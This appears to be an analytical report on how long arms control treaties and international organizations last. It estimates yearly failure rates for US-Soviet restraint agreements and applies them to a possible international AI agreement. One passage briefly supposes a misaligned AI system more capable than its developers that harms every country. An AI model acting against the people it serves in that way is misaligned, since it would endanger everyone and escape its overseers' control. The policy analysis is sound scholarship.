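Members review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The review conference in New York failed to do so on 22 May 2026, after four drafts by its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam. It was the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the war over Iran as the main cause. Delegates could not agree on a paragraph that described Iran's noncompliance and said it could never acquire nuclear weapons. When Viet proposed a narrower agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

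The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the United States, which insisted on the references to Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes Viet calling the result "disastrous for this regime". So far that looks too strong, because a review document doesn't change any member's obligations and no member withdrew after the failures of 2015 and 2022. But repeated deadlock makes it harder to strengthen the rules, for example by making the Additional Protocol compulsory.

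### Why so few states built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then, though India and South Africa did later. Robichaud cites the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that most forecasts from 1949 to 1964 treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, only North Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb.

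Several states abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden explored building a bomb for years before giving up the idea in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival programmes and later joined the treaty. South Africa decided in 1989 to dismantle its six warheads, and is still the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

Alliances explain part of this record. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Protection gave each power leverage over states that wavered. In the 1970s American officials pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. In 1988 they made Taiwan shut down a reactor after an informant exposed weapons research. Exporters also tightened controls after India's 1974 test,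 which made nuclear equipment harder to buy. These measures worked best on countries that depended on American protection or trade, and much less well on North Korea, which depended on neither.

The treaty's own contribution is hard to judge. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted weapons and never joined, and South Africa joined only after giving its weapons up, so the states that did join were, on the whole, less likely to cheat. Many states that could have built a bomb also probably never wanted one enough, though early forecasters had assumed that every such state would build one. US allies such as Japan and West Germany may still have given up a large benefit. Inspections gave states that held back some assurance that their neighbours were doing the same, and more than a promise alone would have given.

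### Whether an AI agreement could tolerate a defection

The NPT has outlasted its breaches partly because each did limited damage. North Korea's bomb made East Asia more dangerous, but American protection still deters an attack on South Korea and Japan, and neither has built its own nuclear weapons. By contrast, a misaligned AI system more capable than its developers could harm every country, including those that had kept an AI agreement, and threatening to retaliate against the state that built it would not undo the damage.

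The more harm a single breach does, the more reliable the members have to be. Suppose that 20 states could each build such a system, and that each independently has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a successful secret breach. Over thirty years, the expected number of breaches is three. The world would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through the period if it could tolerate three breaches, but only about a 5 percent chance if it could tolerate none.

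A country that breaks the treaty may still be far from having a bomb. Iraq and Libya were both caught before they had one, and Iran, after decades of work, is not known to have one. An AI agreement could create a similar margin by setting its limits well below the dangerous level, so that a violator would still be far from it when others found out. Large data centres may also be easier to find than a small centrifuge hall. Robichaud notes that the computer clusters used to train AI can be located, though it is hard to tell from outside whether their owners are using them for something harmful.

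The margin would have to be wide, however, because three of the four secret programmes stayed hidden for about nine years or more, and AI developers can make a great deal of progress in far less time. The NPT's inspections also improved mainly in response to failures, since states accepted the Additional Protocol only after Iraq had shown them what the older rules missed. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules for AI need not be fatal if there are enough warning signs to prompt stronger ones. That depends on the first serious breach being small enough to learn from, and on the limits keeping pace with the technology. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous system with fewer chips, a limit that once left years to respond might leave only weeks.

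## What large datasets of treaties and organizations show

The nuclear agreements are famous partly because so many of them broke down or came close. Researchers have also compiled long lists of treaties and international organizations, including obscure ones, to measure what share of them ended. These lists show that states rarely leave the treaties they join. But few of those treaties resemble a limit on weapons between rivals, and the data leave out several ways such limits fail.

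### Counting agreements that have not ended

Many of the agreements in these datasets are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these cases censored. Leaving them out would make agreements look too short-lived, because only the failures would remain. Treating them as permanent would also be wrong, since some may still end.

Survival analysis deals with this by counting each agreement only up to its present age. Suppose that, of ten agreements, two ended at age ten, four are still in force at age fifteen, and the other four reached age twenty, when one of them ended. Eight of the ten lasted beyond ten years, and three of the four that reached twenty lasted beyond that. The estimated chance of lasting more than twenty years is therefore 8/10 × 3/4, or 60 percent. Dropping the four young agreements would give 50 percent, and counting them as successes would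 give 70 percent.

The method assumes that young agreements will face the same risks at twenty years old as the older ones did, which may be false if world politics has changed since then. Researchers also use a related method, the proportional hazards model, to compare the yearly risk of different groups while holding other recorded differences constant.

### How international organizations end

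Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ended, after an average of 23 years. That average leaves out the 343 still running, so it is not the life expectancy of an organization.

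Members replaced 61 of the dead organizations with a successor and dissolved 58 outright. Another 48 ended through inactivity, and 40 merged with or joined another body. Most organizations have no end date, so only four ended because their founding treaties expired, as New START did.

The total depends heavily on what counts as an ending. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) treat an organization that merged or gained a successor as still alive. They count 136 deaths among 532 organizations, with about 0.7 percent dying in a typical year.

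International organizations end more often around times of political upheaval. About 29 percent of existing organizations ended in the 1940s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that security organizations, which include alliances and disarmament bodies, faced about 80 percent more risk each year of ending without a successor than economic organizations did. Technical and scientific bodies faced about half the risk of economic ones, and when they did end, another organization often took over their work. The pattern was similar around the First World War. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, the only two security bodies both ended during the war or in the decade after it, as did two of the 19 technical ones.

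Larger organizations lasted longer. Each additional member was associated with about a 3 percent lower yearly risk of ending, although this may be partly because successful organizations attract members. *What Kills International Organisations*, a later article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of organizations ending. Shocks were more likely to end organizations that were new or small, or that dealt with issues that create winners and losers. An AI agreement between a few leading powers would start with all three weaknesses.

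Risk also appeared to fall with age, levelling off at about 50 years. Organizations may become more entrenched as they age, because staff gain expertise and governments adapt their own rules to the organization's. But the same pattern would appear if fragile organizations died first. Suppose half of a group runs a constant 5 percent yearly risk and the other half a constant 1 percent. The group's average risk starts at 3 percent and falls to about 1.5 percent after fifty years, even though no organization has become safer. The First World War figures also give some reason to doubt that age helps. The organizations that survived were on average only a year older than those that did not, but they had twice as many members.

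### Organizations that exist without working

An organization can formally exist long after it has stopped doing anything useful. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarizes it, sorts organizations into those that function, those that have died and "zombies", which keep their name but show very little activity. Gray's example is the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states that stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and resumed them in 2012. Gray also found that the vitality of trade organizations depends on how good their staff are and how freely they can act.

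The large datasets mostly don't capture this difference. They usually record an inactive organization as dead only after ten years without a meeting or other activity, so a zombie that meets once a decade counts as a survivor. The League of Nations counts as alive until 1946, although it had failed to prevent the Second World War. Arms control has had similar cases, such as the INF Treaty's dispute commission, which did not meet for sixteen years. Survival figures are therefore an upper limit on how often cooperation lasted, and the true figure could be much lower.

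### Whether one exit ends an organization

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals by states between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find no rise in recent years. Exits can seem more common than they are because the news often covers threats to leave, and governments carry out only about 10 percent of those threats. The states that do leave tend to want different policies from the other members and to be losing power relative to them. About half later return. The United States, for example, announced in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

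Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested whether such exits lead to the organization's death. On average they did not, and several members leaving in the same year had no clear effect either. An earlier draft of the study found that the risk rose with the share of members leaving. The published version drops two very small organizations where a few departures counted as death by definition, and the effect is no longer statistically significant. Because the result can change with such a modest change to the data, confidence that the effect does or does not exist should be limited.

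By the study's estimate, the departure of a founding member multiplied an organization's risk of death in the following year by about five, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 to 20. In some cases, the same events probably caused both the departure and the death. For example, founders left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, because the Cold War was ending, and that also ended the alliance.

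Organizations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive *longer*. Only five of the 51 that lost such a member later died. The United States left twelve organizations between 1919 and 2011, and all twelve survived. Some reformed to win it back, and in others the remaining members found it easier to agree. But the model's estimate of the risk of death after a powerful state's exit is practically zero. An estimate that low usually means that no organization in the group died in the single year the model covers, which is too little evidence to conclude that such an exit helps.

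These results are not very reassuring for an AI agreement. UNESCO can go on protecting historic sites without the United States. An AI agreement might also keep its secretariat and most of its members after the United States or China left, but it would no longer restrain one of the countries most able to build dangerous systems. Even a temporary exit could do the damage, because the country could train a forbidden system before rejoining.

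### How rarely states leave treaties

Most treaties do not create an organization, so researchers study them separately. Helfer points out in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that scholars had long described governments as either complying with a treaty or breaking it, and had neglected lawful exit. Many treaties include exit clauses, so a government that withdraws is often using an option that the other parties granted in advance. Withdrawal alone doesn't show that the treaty was badly made.

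*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) gives the most detailed count, based on the UN's public register of treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties 74,255 times. They withdrew 1,430 times, but most withdrawals were coordinated, for example because a new treaty had replaced the old one. Only 572, fewer than one for every hundred ratifications, were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound.

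Exits look more common when counted by treaty instead of by individual membership. The 572 exits involved 222 treaties, so about 9 percent of all the treaties lost at least one member this way. For an agreement that needs every major party to stay, this percentage is more relevant than the share of memberships that ended. The table uses Schmidt's counts of the first unilateral exit from each treaty. A treaty can appear in more than one row.

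| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Environmental | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |

Security treaties seem to be the most durable kind. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Security organizations have a high death rate, however, and what the treaty counts leave out helps explain the difference.

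### Why the low exit rate says little about arms limits

Schmidt's data exclude treaties between two countries, because the register often does not show which side ended them. They also exclude collective endings, such as the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. A state that stops complying but never files a notice is not recorded as having left.

Almost none of the failures in the nuclear case histories would therefore count. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were all bilateral. The American and Russian exits from Open Skies came after 2010. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while remaining in the NPT. North Korea's departure from the NPT is the only prominent case of the kind Schmidt set out to measure.

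Most of the treaties that do count are easier to keep than arms limits between rivals. Some merely write down what governments were already doing, as Schmidt notes, and states have little reason to leave such agreements. Rivals who limit their weapons give up something they may badly want, and each has to worry that the other will gain an advantage by cheating. The thousands of memberships held by small states with no such rivalry are therefore very weak evidence of how long two great powers would keep a promise that required this kind of sacrifice.

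### What leaving costs

A low exit rate might still be informative if it reflected a heavy penalty for leaving, since the same penalty could help keep countries in an arms agreement. Schmidt tested for one such penalty by checking whether other countries became less willing to join treaties that the departing state already belonged to. He matched the abandoned treaty's other members with outside countries that were similar in trade, power, type of government and past cooperation with the departing state, then compared how each group's behaviour changed after the exit.

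Fellow members joined 7.9 percent fewer such treaties over the next seven years, relative to countries outside the treaty. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outside countries barely reacted, so the penalty came from the states whose agreement had been broken rather than from a general loss of reputation. Cooperation had not been falling before the exit, which makes it less likely that worsening relations caused both the exit and the decline. The effect was larger when a major power left. Exits from economic and security treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did.

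The estimate rests on very few security cases, so Schmidt also studied France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement governing allied forces on its territory. NATO members ratified fewer treaties alongside France until President de Gaulle's death in 1970, but cooperation with France had recovered by 1972.

A penalty of this size might discourage a government from leaving a fisheries agreement over a minor complaint, but it would hardly stop a government that expected a decisive military or economic lead from advanced AI. Rivals also already tend to cooperate less, so each has less to lose by angering the other.

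### Treaties and executive agreements

The legal form of an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. Julian Nyarko's survival analysis of American agreements from 1982 to 2012 found that treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, outlasted executive agreements, which do not. Senate approval may make a commitment firmer, or presidents may save the harder procedure for agreements they already expect to last. Senate approval does not guarantee that a treaty will last, since presidents withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties after the Senate had approved all three.

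## Estimating a yearly failure rate for restraint agreements

Large treaty datasets leave out most limits on American and Russian weapons, and accounts of famous arms treaties focus on those that collapsed. A short list of agreements chosen by a fixed rule reduces both problems, and readers can check the arithmetic.

### Which agreements to count

The list includes agreements that were legally binding, took effect, and banned or capped the building, holding, testing or placing of weapons, or the size of nuclear explosions. Both the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also had to belong, because an AI agreement would have to bind the leading rivals too. This excludes the 2015 Iran deal, which was a political commitment, and the Open Skies Treaty, which limited no weapons. It also excludes treaties that only govern the use of weapons in war, and protocols in which the nuclear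 powers promise to respect other countries' nuclear-free zones.

Sixteen agreements qualify. Most of the dates come from SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements*, and the Antarctic Treaty's come from SIPRI's 2022 edition. The Congressional Research Service is the source for the dates of SALT I and for the end of the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. A treaty counts as formally ended when it stops binding either of the two powers. Years are counted up to 5 December 2026.

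| Agreement | Took effect | Formal end | Years | First serious defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1961 | In force | 65.5 | None known |
| Partial Test Ban | Oct 1963 | In force | 63.2 | None known |
| Outer Space Treaty | Oct 1967 | In force | 59.2 | None known |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mar 1970 | In force | 56.8 | Iraq, about 1982 |
| Seabed Treaty | May 1972 | In force | 54.6 | None known |
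| Biological Weapons Convention | Mar 1975 | In force | 51.7 | Soviet Union, 1975 |
| Threshold Test Ban | Dec 1990 | In force | 36.0 | None known |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Dec 1990 | In force | 36.0 | None known |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Apr 1997 | In force | 29.6 | Syria, 2014 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1977 | 5.0 | None |
| ABM Treaty | Oct 1972 | June 2002 | 29.7 | Soviet Union, 1983 |
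| INF Treaty | June 1988 | Aug 2019 | 31.2 | Russia, 2008 |
| CFE Treaty | Nov 1992 | 2023 | 31.0 | Russia, 2007 |
| START I | Dec 1994 | Dec 2009 | 15.0 | None |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 | Feb 2011 | 7.7 | None |
| New START | Feb 2011 | Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Russia, 2023 |

### The basic estimate

The sixteen agreements were in force for a total of 587 years, and seven of them formally ended. Dividing seven by 587 gives an erosion hazard of about 1.2 percent a year.

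With only seven failures, chance could have affected the count considerably. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, an average of 2.8 would produce seven or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 14.4 would produce seven or fewer also 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing these averages by 587 gives a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 2.5 percent a year. By the same method, the range for the average number of failures would be 1.1 to 10.2 for a count of four, 3.5 to 15.8 for eight, and 4.8 to 18.4 for ten.

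The division gives an implausible rate of zero for a group with no failures. The usual remedy is to estimate the highest rate at which a record of no failures would not be very surprising. At a constant rate *h*, the chance of no failure in *n* years is e^(−hn). That chance falls to 5 percent when *hn* is ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not formally ended in 57 years, which gives an upper bound of 3/57, or about 5.3 percent a year, on its failure rate. A treaty with that rate would have only an even chance of lasting 13 years, so the long life of a single treaty is weak evidence about its failure rate. The nine surviving agreements have lasted a combined 453 years, which lowers the bound to 0.7 percent a year if they face similar risks.

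### How far other choices move the answer

Of the sixteen agreements in the table, only the last seven have ended. Those seven capped weapons that both powers wanted and were deploying.

| What counts | Failures | Years | Yearly rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen, any formal end | 7 | 587 | 1.2% | 0.5–2.5% |
| All, replaced treaties continue | 4 | 587 | 0.7% | 0.2–1.7% |
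| All, first defection by either power, or formal end | 8 | 487 | 1.6% | 0.7–3.2% |
| All, first defection by any member, or formal end | 10 | 429 | 2.3% | 1.1–4.3% |
| Seven caps, any formal end | 7 | 135 | 5.2% | 2.1–10.7% |
| Seven caps, replaced treaties continue | 4 | 135 | 3.0% | 0.8–7.6% |
| Seven caps, first defection or formal end | 7 | 86 | 8.2% | 3.3–16.8% |

Half of all agreements would fail within about a century at the lowest of these rates, and within eight and a half years at the highest. The choice of which agreements to count affects the rate more than the definition of failure or the statistical uncertainty in the basic estimate does.

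In the second and sixth rows, three endings count as continuations. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty on the day it took effect, and it replaced START I after a delay. Both sides went on observing SALT I after it expired. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, made the same choice when studying how long 29 arms agreements lasted, and acknowledged that counting such treaties as short-lived could change the results. Continuation is the better description if the question is whether states kept holding back, but it is too generous if the replacement was weaker.

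Several agreements have shorter lifespans if failure is dated from the first serious defection. Russia suspended its part in the CFE Treaty in December 2007, and NATO members stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia in late 2011, but the treaty formally remained in force for another twelve years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no successful years by this measure, because the Soviet weapons programme was already running when the convention took effect. The measure can also be too strict. It dates the ABM Treaty's failure to 1983 because of the illegal Soviet radar, a breach that the Soviet Union later corrected.

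If defection by any member counts as failure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also count as failures. Syria joined the latter in 2013, and investigators later established that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI (2026). There may be more cases. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation* (2025) examines China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in its chapter on the Biological Weapons Convention. The table leaves these out because an accusation by one government isn't proof.

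Deciding which treaties count as caps takes judgement, and anyone doing it already knows which treaties failed. The superpowers were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere shortly before they banned such tests in 1963, and both had large stocks of chemical weapons. Counting the Partial Test Ban, the Threshold Test Ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention as caps lowers the yearly failure rate for caps from 5.2 to 2.7 percent, which narrows the gap between the two groups but does not close it.

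### A small rate across 190 states

A treaty with many members can have a very low failure rate per member and still be likely to suffer a breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members today but started with far fewer. If membership averaged about 150 over its 57 years, its members have spent a combined total of roughly 8,500 years in it.

One state, North Korea, has left in that time, a rate of about 0.012 percent per state per year. Across 190 members, that is 2.2 percent a year, or about an even chance of at least one exit in thirty years. Even North Korea's exit is disputed. SIPRI still lists it as a party, with a note that other members contest its status.

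At least four members have run large secret weapons programmes, a rate of about 0.05 percent per state per year. At that rate, a randomly chosen member would have more than a 98 percent chance of going thirty years without starting one. Across 190 members, the rate is about 9 percent a year, so the chance that at least one member starts such a programme is about 59 percent over ten years and 93 percent over thirty. With only four cases, the 9 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent.

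These calculations treat all members alike, but most could not have built a bomb, and the risk came from the few dozen that could. An AI agreement would likewise depend mainly on the states able to train advanced systems. Each new member with that ability would add its own yearly risk, while other new members would add little.

### Whether the rate is constant

The estimates so far assume that an agreement's yearly chance of failure stays the same as it ages. Across all sixteen agreements, the failure rate was 1.4 percent a year during the first twenty years and 1.0 percent afterwards. No agreement has formally ended after its thirty-second year, although those that lasted longer have together spent 167 years beyond that age.

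The seven caps don't show this apparent entrenchment. Their failure rate rose from 3.9 percent a year in the first twenty years to 9.4 percent a year after that. The long-lived agreements that make failure look less likely with age are all of the other kind. Three late endings are too few to show that caps weaken with age, but the record doesn't suggest that they grow stronger.

End dates also complicate the comparison. SALT I, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START all had fixed terms, and none reached twenty years. The ABM, INF and CFE treaties had no end date, and each lasted about thirty years. Most of a fixed-term treaty's risk comes when the term runs out, so its risk isn't constant from year to year.

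Failures may instead cluster in time. Three of the seven endings came between 2018 and 2026: the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and New START. The yearly failure rate was 3.1 percent in that period, against 0.8 percent before. If the true rate had never changed, the chance of at least three of the seven falling in that window would be about 9 percent. If replaced treaties count as continuing, three of only four failures fall there, and the chance of that under the same assumption would be less than 2 percent. Both figures overstate the evidence for clustering, because people noticed the window only after the failures had happened.

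Events outside the table also suggest that failures cluster. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. In March 2025 Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions, which SIPRI describes as the first withdrawal from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland then left the ban on anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing dangers connected with the war in Ukraine. Clustering is therefore more likely than not, in which case a long-run average would overstate the failure rate in a calm decade and understate it in a bad one.

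### How long the gaps last

A failure does less harm if a new agreement soon takes over.

| Agreement that ended | Next treaty limiting the same weapons | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1977 | START I, December 1994 | 17 years |
| ABM Treaty, June 2002 | None | 24 years so far |
| START I, December 2009 | New START, February 2011 | 14 months |
| Moscow Treaty, February 2011 | New START, same day | None |
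| INF Treaty, August 2019 | None | 7 years so far |
| CFE Treaty, 2023 | None | 3 years so far |
| New START, February 2026 | None | 10 months so far |

Excluding the Moscow Treaty, whose successor was ready, these gaps total about 54 years, and only two have closed. That is a replacement rate of roughly 4 percent a year, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two replacements. The table slightly overstates the gaps after SALT I and START I, since other limits, formal or informal, partly filled both.

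A successor treaty can be written early and still never take effect. In 1999 the CFE members signed a revised treaty that would have replaced limits on Cold War blocs with limits on each country. Many refused to ratify it until Russia honoured its promises about its forces in Georgia and Moldova. Only Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan completed ratification, so the revised treaty never took effect, and the old one decayed.

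A fourteen-month gap between agreements was tolerable for nuclear weapons, but the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre so far took less than a third of that time. So an AI agreement would need its successor in force before it ended.

### Biases in the list

A list made from memory would probably have started with the ABM, INF and CFE treaties and New START. Those four alone give a rate of 3.7 percent a year, three times the basic estimate. The result is circular because people remember these treaties for having ended. Few people remember the Seabed Treaty, which has kept nuclear weapons off the ocean floor for 54 years.

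The rule also gives full weight to easy promises, which biases the estimate in the other direction, toward a lower failure rate. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties kept weapons out of places where neither power had stationed them. Without those three, the yearly rate for all agreements rises from 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

A yearly failure rate covers only agreements that have taken effect, so it also leaves out the large chance that governments never bring a negotiated text into force. Budlong worked from a list of 48 arms agreements proposed since 1945, of which only 29 entered into force.

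The list also contains no war between great powers. It begins in 1961, and the main naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s do not qualify because the Soviet Union was not a party to them. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) includes that earlier period, with 29 sets of agreements on conventional forces since 1919. One never took effect. Of the other 28, ten are still in force and 18 have lapsed, been suspended or been replaced. Lippert gives the years of signing but not of ending. If all 18 had lasted until 2026, the 28 sets would have been in force for a combined total of about 2,050 years, and the failure rate would be 0.9 percent a year. The true rate must be higher because the 18 did not last that long.

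Researchers could repeat the estimate with a larger set of agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. A larger list would narrow the interval, but the added agreements would be less and less like a bargain between today's leading powers.

The interval also assumes that the sixteen cases are independent, which they are not. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty cannot legally end while the Threshold Test Ban is in force, so the pair is closer to one surviving agreement than two. The recent endings all occurred amid hostility between the same two governments. If the three since 2018 carry only as much information as one, the interval around the basic estimate widens modestly, to about 0.4 to 2.8 percent, because it was already wide.

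### Which rate applies to AI

Under an AI agreement, developers would have to stop building something they want and are already deploying. The seven caps are the closest match, so their yearly failure rate of 5.2 percent is a better starting point than 1.2 percent.

China's absence from the seven caps weakens the comparison. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* covers selected nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963 that included at least one of the United States, Russia and China, partly to see how China's participation differs. Only six of the sixteen agreements here include all three countries: the Antarctic, Outer Space, Non-Proliferation and Seabed treaties and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. All six are in force, but none is a cap, so the table contains no close precedent, successful or failed, for a Chinese-American limit on advanced AI.

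A calendar year may also be the wrong unit. If agreements fail when technology changes what a party could gain by leaving, the risk depends on how fast the technology advances, and AI is advancing much faster than missiles did. That would push the yearly rate above 5 percent. But a misaligned system would endanger the country that built it, whereas a forbidden missile mainly endangers others. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, though the number of governments that would believe it can't be estimated from the treaty record.

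## Whether lasting agreements lasted because little was given up

All seven caps on American and Soviet weapons have formally ended, while the other nine agreements on the list are still in force. Those nine may have lasted because their members gave up so little. A government loses almost nothing by renouncing a weapon that works badly, that it can easily replace, or that nobody yet knows how to build. If that is why they lasted, they are weak evidence that an agreement on AI would last, because its parties would see themselves as giving up a lot.

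The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a version of this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without being forced to, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign and may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school official who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at its concerts and decides that rehearsing is pointless, without noticing that the orchestra now plays easier music.

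They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", or how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Threatening to retaliate for two periods is enough for each to stop the other from cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

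A fair test first ranks agreements by how much governments thought they were giving up when they signed, and only then looks at which ones lasted. If we inferred that governments gave up little from the fact that a treaty lasted, the argument would be circular.

### Ranking agreements by their cost at signing

Three bans appear to have required countries to give up little by this standard. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits military bases and weapons tests on a continent where no country had stationed weapons. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, but countries could already carry them on submarines, which were mobile and hard to find. A 1977 convention bans changing the weather or other natural processes as a weapon if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War,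 with doubtful results, and no country could produce a storm on demand.

The fourth is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think-tank study of past attempts to restrain weapons, notes that armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Armies therefore kept most of the military benefit and gave up only the ability to blind permanently.

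The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases were valuable, but chemical companies were developing substitutes. Downs and colleagues judged the protocol shallow, citing research that found it formalized cuts polluters were already willing to make, and noting that most of the cuts came before ratification. Their judgment fits the early years better than the later ones. The protocol at first required members to halve their use of CFCs, but within a few years they agreed to a complete phase-out, which substitutes made affordable.

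The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, is among the agreements that required countries to give up the most. The United States scrapped large ships it was already building. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of the American or British tonnage, although many of its naval officers considered 70 percent the minimum for safety. The net sacrifice is still uncertain, because all five governments saved a great deal of money and the US Congress might not have paid to finish the American ships anyway.

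Downs and colleagues also classed three later treaties as deep: the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and START I. They wrote in 1996, when all three were in force, so later events could not have influenced their ranking. But they wondered whether the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet state that would have wanted the weapons no longer existed.

| Agreement | Signed | Cost at signing | What happened |
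|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Low | In force, no known serious breach |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Low | In force, no known serious breach |
| Weather warfare ban | 1977 | Low | In force, no known serious breach |
| Blinding laser ban | 1995 | Low | In force and widely respected |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Low, with substitutes | In force, one large breach later reversed |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | High | Members cheated; ended in 1936 |
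| INF Treaty | 1987 | High | Russia cheated; ended in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty | 1990 | High | Russia suspended it in 2007; ended in 2023 |
| START I | 1991 | High | Both sides made the cuts; expired in 2009, later replaced |

### How well the ranking predicts the outcome

The four agreements in which the parties gave up a lot all ended, while none of the five in which they gave up little did. If the amount given up had nothing to do with survival, the chance that the four endings would fall on exactly those four agreements would be 1 in 126. If START I counts as continuing because New START replaced it, only three agreements ended, and the chance that all three would be among the four in which the parties gave up a lot would be about 5 percent.

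The result weakens when we add agreements that failed even though the parties gave up little. The SALT I interim agreement mostly froze land-based launchers at existing numbers and still lapsed after five years. Open Skies limited no weapons, yet the United States and Russia both left. The two countries also agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each of plutonium that they no longer needed for weapons. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms control arrangements, describes how the United States abandoned its half-built processing plant because of the cost and Russia suspended the agreement. With these three cases included, the chance that all four agreements requiring large concessions would fail by luck rises to about 7 percent. Even these figures overstate the support for the hypothesis, because anyone choosing the cases today already knows how they ended.

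The naval treaty also broke down as the hypothesis predicts, through deliberate cheating over valuable weapons. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each about 20 percent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it noticed. The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended two years later.

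The Montreal Protocol had a serious breach too. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Cheating was still tempting even with a cheap substitute available, but the substitute left so little to gain from it that stopping was easy.

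### Two countries under the same ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows a closer comparison because its two most powerful members agreed to the same terms but valued the weapons very differently.

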